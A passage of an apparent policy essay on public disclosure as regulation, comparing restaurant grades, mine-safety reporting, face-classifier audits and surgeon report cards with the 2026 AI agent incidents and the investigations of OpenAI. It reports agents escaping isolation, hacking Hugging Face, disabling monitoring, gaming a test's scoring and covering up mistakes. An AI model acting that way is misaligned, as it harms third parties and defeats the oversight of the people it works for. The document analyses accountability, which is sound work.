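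Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner, because the hospital data had been the main evidence against lenient marking. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard group that Fung, Graham and Weil run, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003, which could reflect either cleaner kitchens or lenient marking. In New York, which introduced grades later, Ho had already found that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

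Los Angeles also combined publicity with enforcement. Inspectors could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. They shut more than 280 restaurants and cafeterias in the month before grading began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Open--and Making the Grade*, and the new policy included "zero tolerance" for bugs and poor sanitation. Some owners complained that inspectors were closing restaurants for any offence they could find. Those closures, as well as the grade cards, may have contributed to any improvement in 1998.

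### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that publicity adds something to enforcement comes from American mines. Federal inspectors must visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. They can fine the operators, and some violations lead to a mine's closure. Since 2000 their agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, has published violations and injuries on its website, but the site was not popular, and outsiders had to piece together a company's record across its mines.

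In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to announce any "imminent danger order", an especially serious finding by an inspector, within four business days.

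Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, violations per inspection hour fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, but labour productivity in the coal mines also fell by about 0.9 per cent.

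All this information was already public, so the improvement presumably came from putting it where investors would notice it. A company's share price fell 0.41 per cent on average when the company announced an imminent danger order. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the funds' ownership fell more than twice as much after such an announcement as when an order appeared only on the agency's website.

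Public anger after the disaster could have affected large listed companies more than others, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Christensen and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous ten years and had reacted in the same way to a 2006 safety law, which followed earlier accidents and applied to all mines. This makes the result fairly convincing, though it doesn't show what the same financial reports would have achieved without federal inspectors to supply the numbers.

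### A public audit of face classifiers

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. No inspector checked the accuracy of such products at the time. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The published study named the companies and reported that all three products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but that the error rate on darker-skinned women was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for the Chinese product Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM.

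Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Face++ and 17 per cent for IBM, though no law had required the companies to improve. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

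The difference between the named and unnamed companies suggests, but does not prove, that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they might also have been improving from a worse starting point. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its product for pictures of that kind. Even so, a drop as large as 34.5 to 4.1 per cent seems very unlikely to have happened so quickly without the publicity.

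This is the most relevant success for AI developers, because outsiders could run the test without the companies' help and the companies responded without a regulator forcing them to. But the companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. Many safety measures for frontier models, by contrast, delay the launch or make the model refuse more requests.

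### Report cards for heart surgeons

Companies can also improve a published figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because the best surgeons might otherwise look bad for taking the hardest cases.

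The adjustment could account only for what the states' analysts knew, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 per cent die. The overall death rate is 3.6 per cent. If the surgeon stops accepting the very sick patients, the rate falls to 2 per cent with no change in skill, and analysts who cannot see how sick those 20 patients were will think the surgeon has become much better.

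In one survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) looked for this effect in the 1987 to 1994 records of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The study followed everyone who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so they could not improve this group's results by turning people away. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

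After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were 2.4 to 5.3 per cent less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted, as measured by their use of hospitals in the previous year. Heart attack patients in general were no less ill. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Sicker patients were less likely to receive angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass, and their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Hospital spending rose for both groups. By one estimate, deaths among sicker patients also rose, but a second estimate was not statistically significant.

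Earlier researchers had praised New York's report cards because deaths among bypass patients fell after publication began. Dranove and colleagues found the same fall when they looked only at people who had the surgery, and attributed it to the change in who was getting it. They found that publication harmed the patients who most needed help in the years they studied, though some of the short-run effects were good. Teaching hospitals took a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients, who may have had the most to gain from skilled care. Dranove and colleagues also acknowledged that the long-run effects might be better.

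An AI developer that publishes a refusal rate can raise it in similar ways. It can choose easier requests for the test, or train the model to refuse anything that resembles them, including legitimate questions from doctors and security researchers. Critics could learn more by following Dranove and colleagues' method of looking at everybody affected, which here means sampling the model's behavior across all its real use, but usually only the developer has those records.

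### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 relies on publicity much more than the American rules did. It requires companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on how they are keeping slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The law lists topics that a statement may include, but a company can lawfully omit them all, according to Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act*.

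The UK's Modern Slavery Act sets no fines for companies that fail to publish a required statement. The Home Secretary can ask a court to order publication, but the government has admitted that it has never done so, because of the cost and difficulty of assessing compliance (Linklaters, *UK government responds to House of Lords select committee report*). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit group, assessed 16,000 statements from the first five years in *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021). It found that two in five companies persistently failed to comply. It credited the law with raising awareness and encouraging some leading companies and investors to do more, but found no significant improvement in the policies, practices or performance of the vast majority of companies.

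Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* reports government data showing that more than three-quarters of companies included goals in their modern slavery statements in 2023, but only just over half did in 2024–25.

The lack of penalties explains some of this, and both businesses and campaigners blamed it in evidence to an independent review of the Act. But the action cycle would probably have broken even with penalties. A shopper who reads two companies' statements learns what each says about its policies, and almost nothing about whether anyone in its supply chain is working under coercion. Nobody outside the companies measures that, so a careful company has trouble distinguishing itself from a careless one that publishes a well-written statement.

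The government now wants to fine companies that fail to meet the reporting duty. A bill that the Commons passed in November 2026, by 290 votes to 94, would allow penalties of up to £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. It would also require each statement to cover six topics, including how the company identifies risks and checks its suppliers. A company without a policy on one of them would have to say so and explain why. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026) welcomed the changes but said they did not go far enough. The fines should produce more statements, and the new rules should make them easier to compare. But the penalty would still be for failing to report, so a company could report weak checks on its suppliers and avoid a fine. Australia has announced a plan to go further by making it a crime for large companies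 to fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains, unless they took reasonable steps.

### The conditions for publicity to work

In the restaurants, the mines and the face-classifier audit, outsiders took the measurements and applied the same standard to every company. AI developers mostly test their own models, and they can change the tests from one model to the next. Public benchmarks are closer to a hygiene inspection, but they work poorly for testing the most dangerous abilities because publishing the questions is hazardous.

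People also have to see the disclosed result when they make a decision. Diners see a restaurant's grade on the way in, and investors already read financial reports. Few people open a system card before asking a chatbot for help, although a large corporate buyer could assign staff to read one. A letter grade for AI models would be much easier to use, but Leslie, who studied the restaurant grade cards, doubted that letter grades would work everywhere. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he gave the example of health insurers. Their customers want different things, and the insurers might chase a good grade even if it measured the wrong ones. AI customers also want different things, and a security researcher, for example, may prefer the model that refuses least.

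Customers of frontier developers can switch fairly easily, since several companies sell models that do similar work. But diners avoid dirty restaurants to protect themselves, and customers mostly lack that motive when a model's likely victims are strangers. The mine study is somewhat encouraging, because funds sold shares in dangerous mines even though their managers faced no physical danger. The funds may have sold partly because they feared fines and closures, which inspectors could impose. Shareholders in a large technology company have less to fear from a poor safety result that no authority will act on, and they may lose more from a delayed launch.

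For disclosure to lead to improvement, the company also has to be able to fix the problem at a price it can afford. A restaurant can repair its refrigerator, and the face-classifier companies could retrain their products. AI developers can fix some faults too, but nobody yet has a reliable method for making a model safe in situations its developer did not test. A developer that cannot fix a fault quickly has to choose between holding the model back and making the published result look better.

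The face-classifier audit was the only success without an enforcer, and it covered three companies and one fault that outsiders could easily measure. Publicity alone could plausibly work for faults in AI models that customers can test for and would pay to avoid, such as invented citations or poor results in some languages. It is much less likely to work for weapons assistance or for deception that appears only outside tests. American mine regulation is the better model for those faults. Inspectors have a legal right to enter the mines, and a rule requires their findings to be disclosed to investors.

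## What companies volunteer about incidents and what investigators obtain

AI developers have no equivalent of the federal mine inspector, so the public learned about OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 in pieces. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer without a person directing each step. In training and testing between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published some of the facts, outside researchers found others on the open internet, and a state attorney general obtained at least one that nobody had made public.

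### Who knew what, and when

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with the fullest account of what its staff knew. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in a new run of the same test were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

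The table combines OpenAI's account with what other people found. The German wiki is an almost abandoned site for software developers where agents posted thousands of messages to one another. Its dates come from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx, Thomas Larsen and other researchers led by the Nightingale Collective. RubyGems is a public store of software packages.

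| Date in 2026 | Who knew or spoke | What they knew or said |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | OpenAI staff, privately | One team sees agents passing messages and reaching the internet |
| 21 June | OpenAI staff, privately | People using OpenAI's internet addresses start viewing the German wiki, and the agents all but stop posting a day later |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff, privately | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
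| 5 July | OpenAI staff, privately | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and shut it down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, publicly | It announces a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | It has evidence that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI, publicly | Its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 5 August | OpenAI, publicly | Staff describe the agents' internal message board at a security conference |
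| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators, publicly | They publish reports on the Hugging Face incident |
| 4 September | Outside researchers, publicly | They reveal the agents' use of the German wiki |
| 5 September | OpenAI, publicly | It admits that it did not disclose the wiki incident |
| By 16 September | Third parties, then OpenAI | Others report an intrusion into RubyGems, and OpenAI acknowledges it |
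| 16 September | OpenAI, publicly | It reports six more incidents, the oldest from October 2025 |
| Early October | OpenAI, publicly | Agents at work inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| By 16 November | OpenAI, to California officials | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence and told the public a day later. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

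Nobody was investigating the wiki. OpenAI staff had apparently visited it 75 days before the researchers published, and neither of the reports of 26 August explicitly mentioned it. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised a framework for deciding what to disclose, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

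This explanation has some merit, because posting on a dormant wiki does much less harm than stealing a company's passwords, and a developer cannot publish every odd thing its models do. But the agents had found a way to write to the internet when OpenAI thought they could only read it, which is useful for other developers to know. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

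The timing of another publication shows how little voluntary openness may cover. On 20 July, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described how a model had failed in new ways when staff used it for long tasks, and how the company had paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The post was fairly candid, and OpenAI had presumably prepared it before it knew about the Hugging Face incident. But it covered only failures that the company thought it had dealt with, and it appeared on the day OpenAI's security team was shutting down compromised machines.

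### OpenAI's reporting framework

The promised rules appeared on 16 September as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A case goes through these steps:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
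2. The safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what they still do not know, and whether it affected anyone outside the company.
3. They place the case on one of three tracks and decide whether to publish it.
4. An employee who thinks they have wrongly decided against publication can take the case to senior leadership.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
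| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | None |

Everyone who makes a decision in this process works for OpenAI. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Staff who are overruled can appeal only to the company's executives, and the framework gives outsiders no right to ask about cases that OpenAI decides not to publish.

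OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track that has no deadline. Flexibility makes sense in such cases because announcing a security flaw before the affected company has fixed it can invite more attacks. OpenAI also says it may issue an initial notice before it has finished investigating. But legal and security obligations can delay publication on any track, and the incidents that worry the public most are likely to be complex and involve other organisations. A company could therefore follow this framework fully and still not disclose its models' most serious incident for months.

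*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the reports that came with the framework. OpenAI's models had covered up mistakes, invented data they could not find, and uploaded files to public websites without asking. One unreleased model had left itself instructions to ignore its developers. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not comprehensive, did not reflect the full range or severity of the cases the framework covers, and did not show how often models misbehave. Readers therefore could not tell how many other cases the company knew of.

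The framework is still better than what came before it. OpenAI says that it favours disclosure even when it does not know how significant an incident is, and an employee who wants to report one can now point to a written procedure. Outsiders can also hold the company to its own words, for example by asking which track a serious incident was on if it comes to light a year late. A few weeks later, the company made the unflattering disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to switch off its monitoring, which suggests that it took the commitment seriously.

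Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards. Chen hoped that OpenAI's example would inform shared standards and regulation. These would be a large improvement, because a company can revise its own reporting rules as easily as it can revise the safety frameworks that Zhu traced.

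### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. After the break-in, METR argued that independent researchers should lead investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

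OpenAI agreed to part of this on 29 July. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, why they joined the attack and whether they tried to conceal it. METR had proposed versions of six of these in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement let METR study the agents' conduct in detail, but not the conduct of the people responsible for them. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company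 had investigated, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

METR received unusually rich material, with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

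METR found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, described the break-in as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could appear to have earned them honestly. A developer that believes OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers, while METR's is a reason to worry about agents deceiving whoever checks their work.

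Unlike readers of a system card, the investigators could also improve their evidence by asking for more. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in drafts that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen more broadly.

Still, METR reported limits on its access. It could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away after the incident, and it could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but OpenAI allowed it to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The agents may also have tampered with some records,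 since they had gained administrator powers over the relevant system a day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought any tampering was unlikely to have changed much but could not rule it out.

METR's three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught them making errors and describing the behaviour of the agents in the transcripts too charitably, and it was not confident that it would have noticed if its analysis agents had lied.

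METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in the future. The investigators said this had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about future invitations.

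OpenAI's own report covered matters that METR could not examine, including the June alert. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents and did not respond when asked about it. Forlini also found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's report from a month earlier, which included code and evidence from its systems. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

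### What the attorneys general asked for

On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included records of when it became aware of the intrusion, its internal reviews, its public statements, and any earlier case in which its agents had entered other people's systems. They also asked it to keep all complaints and recommendations about safeguards for testing, and the identities of staff who knew about any of this.

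These are roughly the subjects METR's agreement excluded. A record of staff complaints could show whether anyone objected before the break-in and who overruled them, as British accounting officers' written objections do. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report harmful activity and stop running tests of this kind until it showed it could control them. OpenAI had already blocked the test involved on 20 July.

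A letter of this kind does not require anyone to hand anything over. Its main force comes from the warning that courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence if a lawsuit follows. This letter was also limited as an investigation because the attorneys general relied on press reports and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. They stated as fact that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, which METR disputed three weeks later. Officials without their own technical staff can easily repeat a company's mistake about its own models.

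California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month or in October (accounts differ). On 16 November he sued the company under state consumer protection and public nuisance law. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state said OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

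IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the 80 cases were ones OpenAI had reported to the state, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have resembled the wiki episode more than the break-in at Hugging Face. There is also no total to compare the count with. METR reported that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single series of tests in July, so the failures could be rare, though one of them compromised another company. To judge the 80 cases, the public would need at least a list giving the date of each, a sentence on what happened, and whether anyone outside OpenAI was affected.

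California says it could not get such details either. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI gave the state a total that it had not given the public, but Bonta's office said the company had not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases. The state therefore lacked most of what it wanted to know about how the failures happened.

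OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and the new framework, and said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

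None of California's allegations had been tried by early December, and the state has an interest in portraying a company it is suing as evasive. But Pusateri's quoted statements did not dispute the number. The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools for getting information, because each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses.

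### Late disclosures at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' working systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Meta also said its AI systems had hacked into places where they should not have been.

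Anthropic's account is more useful than a bare list of incidents because it includes the number of transcripts searched. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. The fourth came to light later, which shows that the results of such a search depend on what the company looks for and how well it looks. Anthropic apparently did not know that its models had broken into anyone's systems until July, when OpenAI's news prompted it to search.

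The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all disclosed their incidents months after the fact. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described a similar pattern across the industry, with disclosures often coming weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the incident. A company may disclose late because it is hiding something, because it needs time to warn the victims, or because it did not notice the incident. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening, and no reporting rule could have made it disclose the break-in sooner. A duty to monitor agents closely would have helped more.

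One company's openness seemed to prompt others to check, which is a benefit of voluntary disclosure. Going first may also attract investigators. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but by early December he had sued only OpenAI.

### Does punishment discourage candour?

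California built part of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. In response, some lawyers at other AI companies will probably advise their clients to publish less, invite no investigators and keep fewer notes. The lawsuit could therefore leave the public knowing less about the next incident, which is a serious objection to relying on penalties.

The deterrence condition for misreporting shows when it holds, once it includes the cost of owning up. Disclosure pays when:

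cost of disclosing < probability of discovery × cost if others discover it

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while hiding it would cost $100 million if discovered, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery. Hiding it has an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If the government doubled every penalty, disclosure would cost $60 million and hiding would have an expected cost of $40 million, so the developer would still keep quiet. Disclosure becomes cheaper if leniency towards companies that come forward cuts its cost to $10 million, or if better detection raises the chance of discovery to 40 per cent. Harsher punishment encourages disclosure only if it falls more heavily on concealment than on the incident itself.

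Aviation is the usual example of how leniency can produce candour. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. OpenAI's position after its June alert was somewhat similar to United's, except that OpenAI did not fully understand its near miss.

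The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, and a pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

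The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it does not stop the FAA from acting on evidence from other sources. A pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years cannot use it to escape a penalty. It works partly because the FAA can punish pilots, who would otherwise have much less reason to seek immunity.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its final reports in lawsuits for damages. The Board can recommend changes but cannot order an airline or manufacturer to make them. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must respond to the Board's recommendations within 90 days.

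Airlines must take part, though. They have to notify the Board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Investigators can enter the site, inspect files and equipment, and issue subpoenas that federal courts enforce. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to help, as OpenAI's researchers helped METR, but the Board leads the investigation and decides what to publish. Meanwhile, the FAA can fine the company or ground its aircraft based on its own evidence.

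These powers matter when companies don't cooperate. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in mid-air. Two months later the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing, the manufacturer, had not supplied the names of the employees who worked on such panels. Boeing supplied them later that day. The Board could not get records of the work itself, because Boeing said it could not find any. Legal powers help less when nobody wrote anything down, which is a good reason to require AI developers to keep records of incidents and who decided what.

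No AI investigator in 2026 had a role like the NTSB's in aviation. METR had the technical skill, but OpenAI set the limits of its investigation. State attorneys general could issue subpoenas, but they are prosecutors, so companies have good reason to deal with them through lawyers. An equivalent body for AI would need METR's expertise, a legal right to see the evidence, and a promise that its conclusions would not go straight into a lawsuit.

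Confidential reporting would also have to work differently at an AI company. Pilots feared the government, but an AI researcher who wants to report a problem is more likely to fear their employer. The fifteen attorneys general had already asked for whistleblower protection when California accused OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety. A government promise of immunity would do little for these researchers, who would need a place outside the company to send a report and legal protection against being fired for sending it.

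The FAA's programme for airlines is a closer model for AI companies. An airline that finds it has unintentionally broken a rule can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out some other way, and then fixes the cause. Under a similar arrangement for AI developers, OpenAI could have claimed leniency for several of the six incidents it reported in September. It would have had a weak claim for the wiki and RubyGems incidents, because outsiders published first.

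Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish honest failure from blameworthy conduct. They want developers to record consequential decisions before acting on them, including who decided and who objected. After a serious incident, a public review would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, not by how it turned out. Developers could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that ended badly, but they could not defend ignoring a warning without a written reason. A review of OpenAI's conduct would then depend heavily on what the on-call staff wrote down on 27 June when they let the test continue.

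## Evaluators and committees that can ask but not compel

OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could see in August, and developers have similar control over most outside testing of their models. An evaluator needs the developer to share a model early enough for the results to affect the launch, and to agree to publication. No British law entitles anyone to any of this. MPs put some good questions to four of the largest developers in October 2026, but they had few ways to make anyone answer.

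### Testing by agreement

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Two years later, a minister said in a written answer that it had tested more than 30 models, before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The arrangement has given it valuable access. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

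Companies agreed at a summit in November 2023 to testing before release, but a committee of MPs reported the next year that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

Ministers have been reluctant to say which developers let AISI test their models. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government may have feared that publicity would make developers less cooperative. But its silence also protected any developer that had refused, because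 a published list would have shown which developers were missing.

AISI lost some of its access in September. Anthropic let American bodies, but not AISI, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI reportedly could not test these in advance either, because the White House had asked both companies to let American officials go first (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). People in Britain feared that the American government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

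The White House restored UK access to new AI models around 12 October, after Narayan had lobbied it (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The agency depends on the goodwill of American companies, and for about six weeks it had also depended on that of the American government.

The public knows some of this because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. His letter was much more specific than Narayan's reply in January, and the disclosure does not seem to have harmed the government.

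### Permanent access for evaluators

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, recounts that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Amodei made the promise in an essay arguing that developers should improve their most capable models more slowly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

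Access of this kind would solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. Evaluators with permanent access could take their time, search for themselves and follow up on things nobody had thought to show them. They would also have less reason to worry about being invited back, although the developer could usually revoke their access. And like employees, they might be able to read many documents without having the right to publish them.

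That last limit has already caused an argument. Anthropic gave METR internal data and documents so it could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. The access was worth having because outsiders would have had little reason to believe such a figure from Anthropic alone, but the published report had redactions.

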